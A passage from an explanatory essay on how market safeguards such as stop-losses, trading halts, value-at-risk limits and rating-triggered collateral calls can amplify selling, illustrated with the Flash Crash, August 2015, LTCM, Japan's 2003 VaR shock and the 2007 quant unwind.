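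At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's "stop logic" trips when waiting stop-loss orders would trade outside a permitted price range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). FIA's *Special Report*, from the futures industry's trade association, explains that this gives new orders a chance to fill the stop-losses before the stop-losses drive the price down further. The pause is therefore evidence that stop-losses were about to trade at the bottom of the market, but it doesn't show how many there were.

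When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally. But CME has an interest in that conclusion, and a pause that trips only at extreme prices will often come just before a rebound, even if it doesn't cause one. The mutual fund's sales are better evidence. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was climbing. Since the fund was still selling, the recovery must have come from buyers returning. Their return was only partial, because CFTC staff found that the gap between bids and offers soon went back to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before the crash.

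Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many automated traders had set their systems to pause after an unusually large price move, in case the data were wrong or the firm was about to exceed its risk limits. These pauses involved no selling, but around 2:45 many were triggered at about the same time because the fall in the futures had spread to shares. Some firms came back with fewer or lower bids, and others left the market.

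Sell orders kept arriving, and some were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades, many of them from small investors' orders, took place at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because firms had withdrawn both their bids and their offers to sell. Any stop-loss that tripped in those minutes became a market order and executed at whatever price was available. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

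### 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges added a safeguard called limit up-limit down, which keeps each share within a moving price band. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share halts for at least five minutes. The first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when a worldwide sell-off reached New York.

Futures had already fallen by their 5% limit before the stock market opened at 9:30. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the opening of the SEC staff research note that gives these figures. Many other exchange-traded products, most of which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, did far worse. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders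 buy the fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell the holdings. The National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)* quotes the note's finding that exchange-traded products had been less volatile than company shares over the previous four weeks.

In the first half-hour of trading on August 24, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) received six times the usual number of market orders. For exchange-traded products, the volume of orders waiting near the current price was more than 90% below normal in the minutes after the open. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser whose stop-losses were set to limit losses to 15% but sold at losses of 30%.

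Trading halted 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 halts in just 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. Dan Gray of the SEC staff explained why so many halts were repeats at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016). NYSE Arca, which lists most of these products, limited how far a price could move in the auction that ended a halt. If sellers could not find enough buyers within that limit, their orders probably went straight into ordinary trading, which soon halted again. The halts also hindered the recovery, since 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*).

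Stacey Cunningham, the NYSE's chief operating officer, told the same meeting that market makers had stayed away partly because they could not be sure of hedging what they bought while futures were at their limit. They also feared that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, as they had in 2010. Many firms' own risk systems, required by an SEC rule, also briefly pulled them out of the market.

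A market-wide safeguard would have halted all share trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, but it did not trip because the published index fell only 5.2%. The index used Friday's prices for NYSE shares that opened late until they started trading, just as it had on the Monday of the 1987 crash. The late openings also made funds harder to value, but they cannot fully explain why funds fell below the value of their holdings. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, whose shares all opened on time, fell as far below the value of its holdings as a leading S&P 500 fund did.

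How much of the selling came from stop-losses is uncertain. Market orders made up more than 90% of the large order surpluses left unmatched in NYSE Arca's reopening auctions as prices fell, while orders with a price limit made up more than 90% as prices rose. A wave of stop-losses would produce this pattern, but so could other market orders, since a triggered stop-loss becomes a market order like any other. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* notes that the SEC staff did not identify the source of the extra market orders, although the consensus on the advisory committee was that stop orders without a price limit were a problem. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the exchange's decision to stop accepting stop orders among several changes. Brokers can still watch the price for a customer and send a market order when it reaches the stop, so the thresholds remain even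 though the exchange no longer holds them.

### Halting a seller and halting a buyer

A safeguard that halts a seller reduces the pressure on a falling price, but one that halts a buyer or a market maker removes support, even though its owner has sold nothing. Each remaining sale then moves the price further, which raises the feedback gain for everyone else's stop-losses. In the crowded version of the $100 example, market makers could turn a cascade that dies out into a collapse by leaving the market.

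A trading halt stops buyers as well as sellers, so its effect depends on what buyers can do during the halt and after it. In 2010 they had five seconds to enter orders, and the price recovered. In 2015 a halted fund was also closed to the traders who would have bought it cheaply, and the cap on reopening prices left many sellers waiting. The 15-second wait before a halt seems to have worked better. Cunningham estimated that prices reached the edge of their bands about 5,500 times that day in 2015 and that only 23% of those cases ended in a halt. These are not controlled comparisons, and the 2015 drop, unlike the sudden one in 2010, began with real bad news from abroad.

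A market maker that reaches the limit on its holdings can also switch from buying to selling. In 2010, high-frequency traders bought contracts until they held as many as they wanted, then sold most of them into the falling market. Each firm sets such limits to protect itself and cannot see its competitors' limits. According to Cunningham, 24 August 2015 was the first market-wide shock in which market makers saw how their newer risk systems behaved, and some of them changed the settings afterwards.

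## How do value-at-risk limits turn volatility into forced selling?

A stop-loss order trips when a price reaches a set level. Many banks also use limits on value-at-risk (VaR), which respond to how much prices have been moving in either direction. They set these limits for individual traders and trading desks as well as for the whole firm. VaR is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $2 million, it should lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred. A rise in volatility, the typical size of price changes, can push a position over its limit even if the bank has bought nothing and lost no money.

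### From a loss limit to a position limit

If daily price changes follow the normal bell curve, a fall of more than 2.33 standard deviations happens about one day in a hundred. The standard deviation of daily price changes is the daily volatility, so a bank that limits its VaR has to satisfy:

position × 2.33 × daily volatility ≤ loss limit

Suppose the loss limit is $2.33 million and volatility is 1% a day. The bank may then hold up to $100 million of the asset. If volatility rises to 1.5%, the largest permitted position falls to about $67 million, so a bank holding the full $100 million has to sell about $33 million. The sale brings the estimated chance of losing more than $2.33 million back down to 1%, which is sensible for that bank.

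Now suppose that 20 banks hold a total of $2 billion of the same asset, each under the same limit, and that every $100 million they sell raises the asset's daily volatility by 0.05 percentage points.

| Round | Daily volatility | Holdings allowed, all 20 banks | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | $2,000m | none |
| 1 | 1.50% | $1,333m | $667m |
| 2 | 1.83% | $1,091m | $242m |
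| 3 | 1.95% | $1,023m | $68m |
| 4 | 1.99% | $1,006m | $17m |
| End | 2.00% | $1,000m | none |

The news raised volatility by half a percentage point, and the banks' sales raised it by another half point. If only one bank had followed the rule, its sales would have raised volatility from 1.50% to 1.52%, and it would have kept about $66 million of its $100 million.

The example leaves out losses on assets the banks still hold. A bank that ties its loss limit to its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would have to lower the limit after such losses and sell more. The rounds would also be slower in practice, because banks estimate volatility from weeks or months of past prices.

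### Roulette and poker

Danielsson and Shin distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system, from endogenous risk, which comes from the actions of the people in it. A roulette player faces exogenous risk because no bet changes where the ball lands, whereas a poker player's outcome depends on what the other players do. A VaR estimate based on past prices treats market risk as exogenous. Danielsson and Shin think this assumption does little harm in orderly markets but fails in a crisis, when banks need the estimate most.

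A bank that treats other banks' sales as independent events will greatly underestimate the chance of everyone selling at once. Similarly, if the pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge had walked independently, there would have been practically no chance of a thousand of them falling into step, but Danielsson and Shin argue that this was almost certain once the bridge was crowded and a gust of wind had moved it.

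The same mistake can spoil a stress test, in which a bank calculates what a large shock would do to its portfolio. If the bank assumes that the rest of the market stays the same, it leaves out the further losses it would suffer when other banks respond to the shock by selling.

### A model of traders who create their own volatility

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, built a model with two groups of investors. One group, value investors such as households and pension funds, buys more of a risky asset when its price falls. Random shocks to their demand are the only outside disturbance, and the typical size of these shocks never changes. Without banks, volatility would therefore be constant, at a level the paper calls fundamental volatility.

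The second group, the banks, are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about expected profit and do not mind uncertainty. They would buy without limit if they could, but each has to keep enough capital to cover its VaR:

holdings = capital / (α × volatility)

Here α is the number of standard deviations of loss that the capital must cover. Leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital, is therefore 1 / (α × volatility), so it halves when volatility doubles.

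When a shock lowers the price, the banks lose capital and have to sell some of their holdings to the value investors, who will buy them only at a lower price. The price therefore falls further than it would have from the shock alone. The banks allow for this when they estimate volatility, but their estimate also determines how much they sell, which in turn affects volatility. The market is in equilibrium when the volatility that banks expect equals the volatility that their trading produces. In the example of 20 banks, this happens at 2%. At that volatility they are allowed to hold $1 billion, and the sales that bring them down to $1 billion raise volatility to 2%.

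The model has an exact solution:

volatility = fundamental volatility × *x* e^(−*x*) Ei(*x*), where *x* = α²δ / *V*

*V* is the banks' total capital, δ measures the size of the value investors, and Ei is a standard mathematical function called the exponential integral. The formula gives these values:

| Banks' capital, as a multiple of α²δ | Volatility, as a multiple of its fundamental level |
|---|---|
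| none | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 |
| 0.33 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

Banks with almost no capital hold too little of the asset to affect its price, while those with plenty can absorb the shocks and make the market calmer than it would be without them. Banks between these extremes hold enough to move the price but have too little capital to keep their holdings when the price falls. If losses reduce their capital from 1 to 0.33, volatility more than doubles, even though the outside shocks are no larger. The VaR rule then requires the banks to cut their holdings by about 84%, whereas the loss of capital alone would have required a cut of two-thirds.

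In the model, the bankers' attitude to risk never changes, and the VaR limit alone makes them act as if they were afraid. The limit can also make the prices of unrelated assets fall together, because when a loss on one asset uses up capital, banks sell some of everything they hold. Diversification then gives less protection than past prices suggest.

An earlier version, *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2009), had many possible equilibria, because the banks traded in a way that produced whatever strength of feedback they expected. The 2012 version selects one equilibrium by requiring volatility to disappear when there are no value investors, who are the only source of shocks. This is a reasonable mathematical condition, but nothing guarantees that traders in a real market will settle on the same expectations.

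### Why the danger grows in calm markets

A VaR limit allows the largest positions when measured volatility is lowest. In the example of 20 banks, another $100 million of sales at a volatility of 1% would reduce permitted holdings by about $95 million, a feedback gain of 0.95. At a volatility of 2%, the same sales would reduce them by only $24 million. The selling is most dangerous at the start, when measured risk is low, and slows as the banks' holdings shrink.

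Danielsson and colleagues plotted two-year changes in the accounts of Barclays, a British bank, from 1992 to 2010. For each extra pound of assets, the bank's debt rose by almost exactly a pound, but its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less, barely moved. The researchers attribute this to measured risk falling during booms. They also argue that the extra lending itself keeps markets calm, so the causation runs both ways.

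In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2013), Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand simulated a year and a half of prices twice with the same random shocks, once with banks subject to VaR limits and once without those banks. The price rose much further and then crashed harder when the banks were trading. They conclude that ordinary risk models underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis. They think such models may be adequate on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but not on the remaining days, when crises happen.

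The model does not fully support the idea that a longer calm leads to a worse crash. Volatility in the model depends only on how much capital banks have today, so two years of calm have the same effect as two weeks if both leave banks with the same capital. Danielsson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the 2009 paper. Their argument that weaknesses accumulate over time is plausible, but it comes from financial history rather than the model.

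### LTCM and the yen in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund that borrowed heavily. It bought assets that were hard to sell, such as older US Treasury bonds, and bet against similar ones that were easier to sell, such as newly issued Treasuries. It made money when the two prices moved closer together. According to Danielsson and Shin, its success attracted imitators, including trading desks at large investment banks. Competition reduced the profit on each trade, and calm markets encouraged LTCM and its imitators to borrow more.

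On 6 July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its bond arbitrage desk, which made trades similar to those of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). As firms closed their positions, they sold the securities that LTCM and its imitators owned and bought the ones those funds had bet against. The price gaps between the two widened, and the losses led lenders to demand more cash or securities from traders who had borrowed heavily. To meet these demands, those traders had to close their positions too, which widened the gaps again.

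LTCM is good evidence that calm markets can lead traders into similar, heavily indebted positions. It is weaker evidence about VaR limits, because Danielsson and Shin attribute the forced selling to lenders' demands. They also infer the feedback from the order of events, without measuring how much of the losses it caused. Their claim that such a collapse was nearly certain under the right conditions is hard to test with a single case.

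A few weeks later, the currency market gave a clearer sign of crowded positions. Many traders had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets. On 7 and 8 October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112, then recovered to 119. Over the week it lost about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Bad news about the American economy should have hurt the dollar against both currencies, so the difference suggests that traders were closing positions funded in yen. Danielsson and Shin think stop-loss orders probably made the fall worse, so this episode doesn't isolate the effect of VaR limits either.

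### Japan's "VaR shock" of 2003

The Japanese government bond market is the case most closely associated with VaR limits. A bond's yield, the return to someone who buys it at its current price, rises when the price falls. The yield on ten-year bonds rose from 0.5% in June 2003 to 1.6% in September, according to an analyst's note in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*. An investor who bought a new ten-year bond at the June yield would have lost about 10% of its value. The typical daily change in the yield, measured over 60 days, increased from 0.02 to more than 0.07 percentage points.

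A bank exactly at its limit would have had to sell more than 70% of its bonds after this increase in volatility. According to the note, Japanese banks sold because their VaR had exceeded their limits, and their selling led to more selling until yields were high enough to attract buyers who did not follow VaR rules. Business Recorder reports a similar account from J.P. Morgan analysts, who say foreign investors also had to sell. GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility*, a trade press article on the June sell-off, adds that higher volatility forces sales only if a bank's policies rigidly require it to trade when it exceeds its limit.

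Bank of Japan economists Nakayama, Baba and Kurihara gave more weight to the news, concluding in *Price Developments of Japanese Government Bonds in 2003* (2004) that the swings in yields basically reflected changing views of Japan's economy. They also mention American interest rates, expectations about monetary policy, and hedging by financial institutions, which sometimes moved prices when many institutions did it together. Yields rose sharply in two bursts, from late June to early July and from late August to early September, and a single run of forced sales would not easily explain the gap between them. Most likely, better economic news started the rise and the banks' limits made it steeper, but how much steeper is uncertain.

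Japanese officials still use the episode when they estimate future interest costs on government debt, according to an article from Japan's Ministry of Finance. In May 2013, daily yield changes were the largest since 2008, and the J.P. Morgan analysts warned that the central bank's large-scale bond purchases could unintentionally cause another VaR shock.

Japanese yields have been rising again in recent years. *Rising Yield Curve Pressures and Banks Resilience* (2026), by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, mainly examines how well Japan's banks could absorb losses from higher rates. It also describes "bear funds", offered by some securities firms, which gain value when interest rates rise. A bank that bought one in advance would lose less in a sell-off and might have less to sell. But even if all the banks had enough capital to survive a rise in yields, their internal limits could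 still make them sell at the same time.

### American banks in 2008

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested the rule on a larger data set covering the eight largest American banks and securities firms, including Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan Chase. During the financial crisis, the firms' VaR per dollar of assets rose more than five standard deviations above its pre-crisis level. A bank that follows the VaR rule should then reduce its leverage until its total VaR again matches its capital. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, leverage did fall by more than five standard deviations, while the ratio of total VaR to capital barely changed.

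Adrian and Shin also looked at five investment banks individually. Under a strict VaR rule, leverage should halve when VaR per dollar of assets doubles, so the slope of log leverage against log VaR per dollar of assets should be −1. Their estimates range from −0.38 to −0.48, which means that a doubling of VaR per dollar of assets went with a fall in leverage of only 23 to 28%. The firms followed the rule loosely over the whole period, but during the crisis the slope for the group was close to −1.

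We would expect this pattern if banks normally have some room below their limits and lose it in a crisis. Suppose each of the 20 banks in the earlier example holds $80 million although its limit allows $100 million. When volatility rises to 1.5%, each has to sell $13 million at first instead of $33 million, and volatility settles at about 1.72% instead of 2%. This buffer helps a good deal, but if every bank keeps the same one, they all reach their limits when volatility hits 1.25% and start selling together. Buffers of different sizes would spread the sales out.

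Adrian and Shin's evidence doesn't show whether the banks' own limits caused them to sell. In their model, lenders could impose the same rule. A bank with a lot of debt may be tempted to gamble, because its owners keep the profits while its lenders share the losses. Lenders can prevent this by lending less when markets become riskier, cutting just enough to keep the bank's chance of failure constant. The timing in 2008 is compatible with this explanation. Leverage had already dropped by the end of the year, while the banks' measured VaR, which was based on past prices, kept rising until June 2009. If lenders caused much of the selling, removing the banks' internal limits would not have prevented it.

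### Would banks be safer without the limits?

Managers and regulators can suspend a limit when enforcing it could do harm. British life insurers normally had to show that they would remain solvent if the stock market fell by another 25%. The authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and when shares fell again in 2002, they relaxed it to avoid forced sales. Such exceptions weaken the feedback, but a limit that firms expect to be lifted in a crisis does less to discourage them from taking risky positions beforehand.

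A bank that ignores its limit also takes a risk. If one of the 20 banks keeps its $100 million holding while volatility rises to 2%, its VaR is $4.66 million, twice its limit. If the bank then fails, it may have to sell everything at once.

Research is mixed on whether VaR limits do more harm than good. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) simulates markets with and without VaR limits, and finds lower average prices and higher volatility in those with them. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, models a whole economy in which banks lend to firms that may default. In this model, the VaR rule makes lending more expensive by an amount that varies over the business cycle, which amplifies shocks. But Samiri also finds that under some conditions the rule makes banks' leverage rise in bad times, which softens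 the effect on lending.

The best theoretical case for the limits comes from one of the critics of VaR rules. Danielsson and Zigrand (2008) found that a VaR limit can reduce the chance of a system-wide failure by restraining banks from taking risks at one another's expense. But in their model the limit also made assets harder to sell, made prices move together more, and meant that at times there might be no price at which buyers and sellers would trade.

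## What made quantitative funds lose together in August 2007?

In the first half of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in history lost between 5% and 30%. Almost all of them chose shares with computer models, and they had built their portfolios so that moves in the whole market would hardly affect them. In the worst week, the week of Monday 6 August, the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5%.

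Hedge funds and their lenders keep their trading records secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple quantitative fund in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* and used its results to infer what had happened to real ones.

### Why the funds borrowed and why they matched

A market-neutral long/short equity fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million. If every share drops by 10%, the fund loses $10 million on the first group and makes $10 million on the second. If the first group returns two percentage points more than the second, the fund makes $2 million whether the market rises or falls.

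That is a 2% return on $100 million of investors' money. A fund that holds the same positions with only $25 million of capital earns 8%. Khandani and Lo calculate leverage by adding the long and short positions and dividing by the fund's capital, so this fund's leverage is 8:1.

Funds needed more leverage to maintain their returns as their strategies became less profitable. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.15% a day in 2006. By then a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. Growing competition probably contributed to the decline, since the average long/short fund in one database grew from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. The funds might all have been safer with less borrowing, but any fund that cut back alone would have reported lower returns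 than its rivals.

Two such funds can own much the same shares without any contact between them, because they search the same price histories and company accounts and find the same patterns. For example, shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets tend to beat expensive ones. Many funds also control their risks with the same commercial software.

A position is crowded when so many investors hold it that one large holder's exit causes losses for the rest. The reason for holding it doesn't matter. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even numbers. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered ones rise, and every other fund that follows the strategy loses money.

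### Three days of losses and a rebound

The simulated strategy buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. Each share gets the following weight, with a negative number meaning a short position:

weight = −(share's return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

The strategy makes money if prices reverse the next day and loses money if yesterday's losers keep falling and yesterday's winners keep rising. A large fund that closes its positions over several days produces that kind of trend, so the strategy's losses can reveal that a fund is doing so. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on about 3,700 American companies.

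| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tue 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wed 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thu 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Fri 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 2:1 leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, a move of 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period based on its 2006 returns. At 8:1, it lost more than a quarter of its capital, in line with the worst losses that real funds reported.

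### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo explain the week as follows.

1. At least one large market-neutral portfolio was closed out, or unwound, very quickly. Its owner may have been a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies that had lost money on mortgage debt and raised cash by selling what was easiest to sell.
2. The shares it had owned fell, and the shares it had shorted rose as it bought them back. Funds with similar positions lost money on both sides.
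3. Those losses led other funds to reduce their positions, either by choice or because they had reached limits set by their lenders. Their trades pushed prices further in the same direction.
4. By Thursday evening the selling had finished or new buyers had noticed the bargains, and on Friday prices sprang back.

The strategy's returns across companies of different sizes fit this account. Over the three days, it made 2.5% among the smallest tenth of companies, whose shares are hard to trade in bulk, and lost 3.5% among the largest tenth, where it had never been very profitable. It lost between 8% and 9.3% in several of the groups in between, where Khandani and Lo expect such funds to trade most.

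The same strategy was barely affected in August 1998, when LTCM and similar funds were in trouble. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms in 1998 combined bond trading with market-neutral share portfolios, so bond losses were less likely to cause share sales. Market-neutral funds were also smaller and probably borrowed less.

Such an unwind hardly shows up in a share index, because the fund buys about as much as it sells. If its trades lower one group of shares by 3% and raise an equal-sized group by 3%, the average doesn't change, but a fund with similar positions and 8:1 leverage loses 24% of its capital. The shared variable was the difference between two groups of prices, so a trading halt tied to an index could not have responded to it. The index did fall on Thursday, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments. Khandani and Lo think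 that selling by funds that mainly own shares, rather than short them, also contributed to the fall.

### How cutting risk locked in the losses

A fund that started the week with $100 million at 8:1 leverage and kept its positions at the same dollar size would have had $74.6 million on Thursday night and $98.3 million on Friday night. If it had halved its positions after Thursday's close, it would have ended the week with $86.4 million. If it had closed them all, it would have stayed at $74.6 million.

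Many funds could not wait for prices to recover. By Thursday night, the losses would have raised the first fund's leverage from 8:1 to almost 11:1. A lender that insisted on 8:1 would have made it cut its positions by a quarter just before the recovery. Frequent checks made such forced sales more likely. Because shares have a new price every few seconds, a lender can react to a large loss on the day it happens, whereas someone who checked this fund only once a week would have seen a loss of 1.7%. But on Thursday night nobody could be sure that Friday would bring a rebound instead of a fourth day of losses.

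### Two unwinds and the missing market makers

In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of some 805 million trades in S&P 1500 companies to study when the selling began, which daily prices can't show. They built five portfolios from well-known stock-picking rules. Three bought shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets, earnings or cash flow, and two bought shares with strong recent prices or earnings. Each portfolio shorted the shares at the opposite end of its ranking.

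The first unwind detected ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. Portfolios of shares that were cheap relative to assets or earnings suddenly dropped, while the other three portfolios gained a little. A longer unwind began at the market open on 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m., with the heaviest losses among financial companies. Shares in Radian, a mortgage insurer, opened at $23.27 that day, fell as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23. Such reversals within the day help explain why the daily simulation showed a small profit that Monday.

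Khandani and Lo also measured how much of the variation in trading volume across companies was explained by their five rankings. This share had never passed 5% before July but exceeded 10% in early August, as we would expect if funds were closing portfolios built on such rankings. This evidence isn't conclusive, because bad news about mortgages would also cause heavy trading in cheap financial shares.

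A faster simulated strategy served as a proxy for market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Every five minutes it bought the shares that had just fallen most and shorted those that had just risen most. In late July it earned about 0.05% per five-minute trade. It made small losses on 6 and 7 August, then lost 0.19% per trade on 8 August, with losses in every industry and among companies of every size.

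Khandani and Lo conclude that some market makers withdrew on 8 August after two days of losses, much as automated traders did in the Flash Crash. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market making, and unlike official market makers they had no duty to keep trading. Those who stayed did very well. Positions opened in response to price moves on 8 and 9 August earned 8 to 9% within five days, even without extra leverage.

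The withdrawal is the least certain part of their account. They infer it partly from trading volume, which was no more concentrated in most of their portfolios on 8 and 9 August than earlier that week, so extra selling didn't seem to explain the larger losses. But trading did become more concentrated in shares with extreme recent price performance, and portfolios of those shares were among the big losers. Their other evidence is a jump in how far each trade moved prices, but it came on 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal.

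### Was anyone forced to sell?

Friday's rebound is good evidence that the funds' models had not simply stopped working. If investors had permanently changed their minds about which shares were worth owning, prices should not have recovered so much in a day. Bad economic news may still explain part of the slide in cheap shares that began in July, since struggling companies tend to have cheap shares and suffer most when credit is scarce.

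It is harder to tell whether the first seller had a choice. Khandani and Lo infer from the speed of the sale and its effect on prices that it was forced, and suggest a lender's demand for more collateral or a decision to reduce risk as possible causes. They have no record of a collateral call, or of a VaR limit or stop-loss being triggered. They also suggest that several managers may instead have decided in early August that it would be prudent to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same positions.

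The alternative explanation is that many funds reacted separately to the same bad news about credit. The episode would then have begun like a common-mode trip, rather than with one fund's sale.

The evidence for a large unwind is also stronger than the evidence for a cascade. A single huge portfolio sold over three days could have produced much the same losses in the simulation even if no other fund had sold. Khandani and Lo infer the later rounds of selling from the growing losses and from how leveraged funds normally respond to losses. To estimate the feedback gain, researchers would need the funds' daily holdings and their lenders' records so that they could separate the first sales from the sales that followed.

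In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have seen the whole picture. This is plausible, since each fund knew only its own positions.

### Crowded positions in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds lost an estimated 4.2% between 1 June and 25 July 2025, while American shares rose by about 8%. MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, found in *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) that heavily shorted, volatile shares rose by more than its model could explain. Shares with similar characteristics also moved together less than before, which MSCI interprets as a sign that funds were leaving crowded positions. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings and calls its explanation plausible. The losses built up steadily over eight weeks, so a sudden forced sale seems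 less likely than in 2007. The rebound was also weaker than in 2007. Funds recovered only about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

In mid-2026, Hedgeweek reported that a strategy of buying recent winners and shorting recent losers had fallen by more than 3% in each of two consecutive weeks, and that the S&P 500 had risen during the second (*Quant funds suffer steepest momentum drawdown since 2023 amid factor rotation*). Market participants said that the strategy's higher volatility had forced some funds with VaR limits to reduce their positions, which added to the selling. These accounts are second-hand, come from unnamed traders, and give no figure for how much of the selling the limits caused.

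In October 2026 the crowding extended beyond quantitative funds to traditional stock pickers. Quantitative funds lost 3.6% that month and stock pickers lost 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since the bank began tracking them in 2016. Shared computer models are unlikely to be the main reason, because the stock pickers lost almost as much. Many funds of both kinds had bought shares in AI and technology companies, and they sold them heavily that month. Renaissance Technologies, one of the best-known quantitative firms, gained 6% (Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*), so trading by computer model did not in itself put a fund in the crowded positions.

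## Why do credit-rating triggers and collateral calls spiral?

Khandani and Lo could only infer that lenders' demands had forced some funds to sell in August 2007. Official investigators had much better records of the near-failure of the insurer AIG in 2008 and the turmoil in British government bonds in 2022. The safeguard in both crises was the collateral call, a contractual demand for more cash or securities to secure an obligation. A call can follow a fall in an asset's price or a cut in a company's credit rating, an agency's grade for how likely the company is to repay its debts.

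A rating trigger is a contract clause that lets a creditor demand collateral, demand early repayment or end the contract when a rating falls below a set level. The rating agency Moody's (2002) asked American companies outside finance to list theirs. Of 771 companies with good or middling ratings, 675 reported at least one trigger, for a total of 2,819. Many triggers only raised the interest rate on a loan. But about a fifth of the listed consequences were demands for collateral or a similar guarantee, and another eighth allowed creditors to declare a default, demand early repayment or sell bonds back to the company.

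### Why every creditor wants one

A creditor who holds collateral can keep it if the borrower fails, while unsecured creditors share whatever remains. A rating trigger gives a creditor that protection when the borrower weakens, and a rating agency does the monitoring. Even a creditor who thinks everyone would be better off without triggers has a reason to ask for one, because other creditors with triggers would otherwise take the borrower's cash first.

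Suppose a company has $800 million of free cash and owns power stations that are worth far more than its debts but would take months to sell. Five trading partners can each demand $200 million of collateral if the company's credit rating falls below A−. Profits weaken, and an agency lowers the rating by one notch, the smallest step on its scale, from A− to BBB+.

1. The five partners demand $1 billion on the same day.
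2. The company pays out its $800 million and still owes $200 million.
3. The agency sees that the company cannot pay a bill on time, which is a much stronger reason for a downgrade than weak profits, and lowers the rating again.
4. The second downgrade lets a bank demand early repayment of a $600 million loan. The company is now $800 million short and has no cash.

Each partner asked for only a quarter of the company's cash. If only three partners had held triggers instead of five, the company would have met every demand and kept $200 million. The first five demands were a common-mode trip, because a single downgrade set them all off. They started a cascade because paying them weakened the company enough to justify another downgrade.

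A missed payment can also trigger clauses in contracts that do not mention ratings. According to CFO magazine, a downgrade of the Californian utility PG&E allowed banks to stop funding its short-term debt. When PG&E failed to repay that debt, it also defaulted on four other kinds of notes and bonds. It went bankrupt and the holders of the short-term debt became unsecured creditors, an outcome that a Moody's executive called "mutual assured destruction" for borrower and creditor.

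### Enron, 2001

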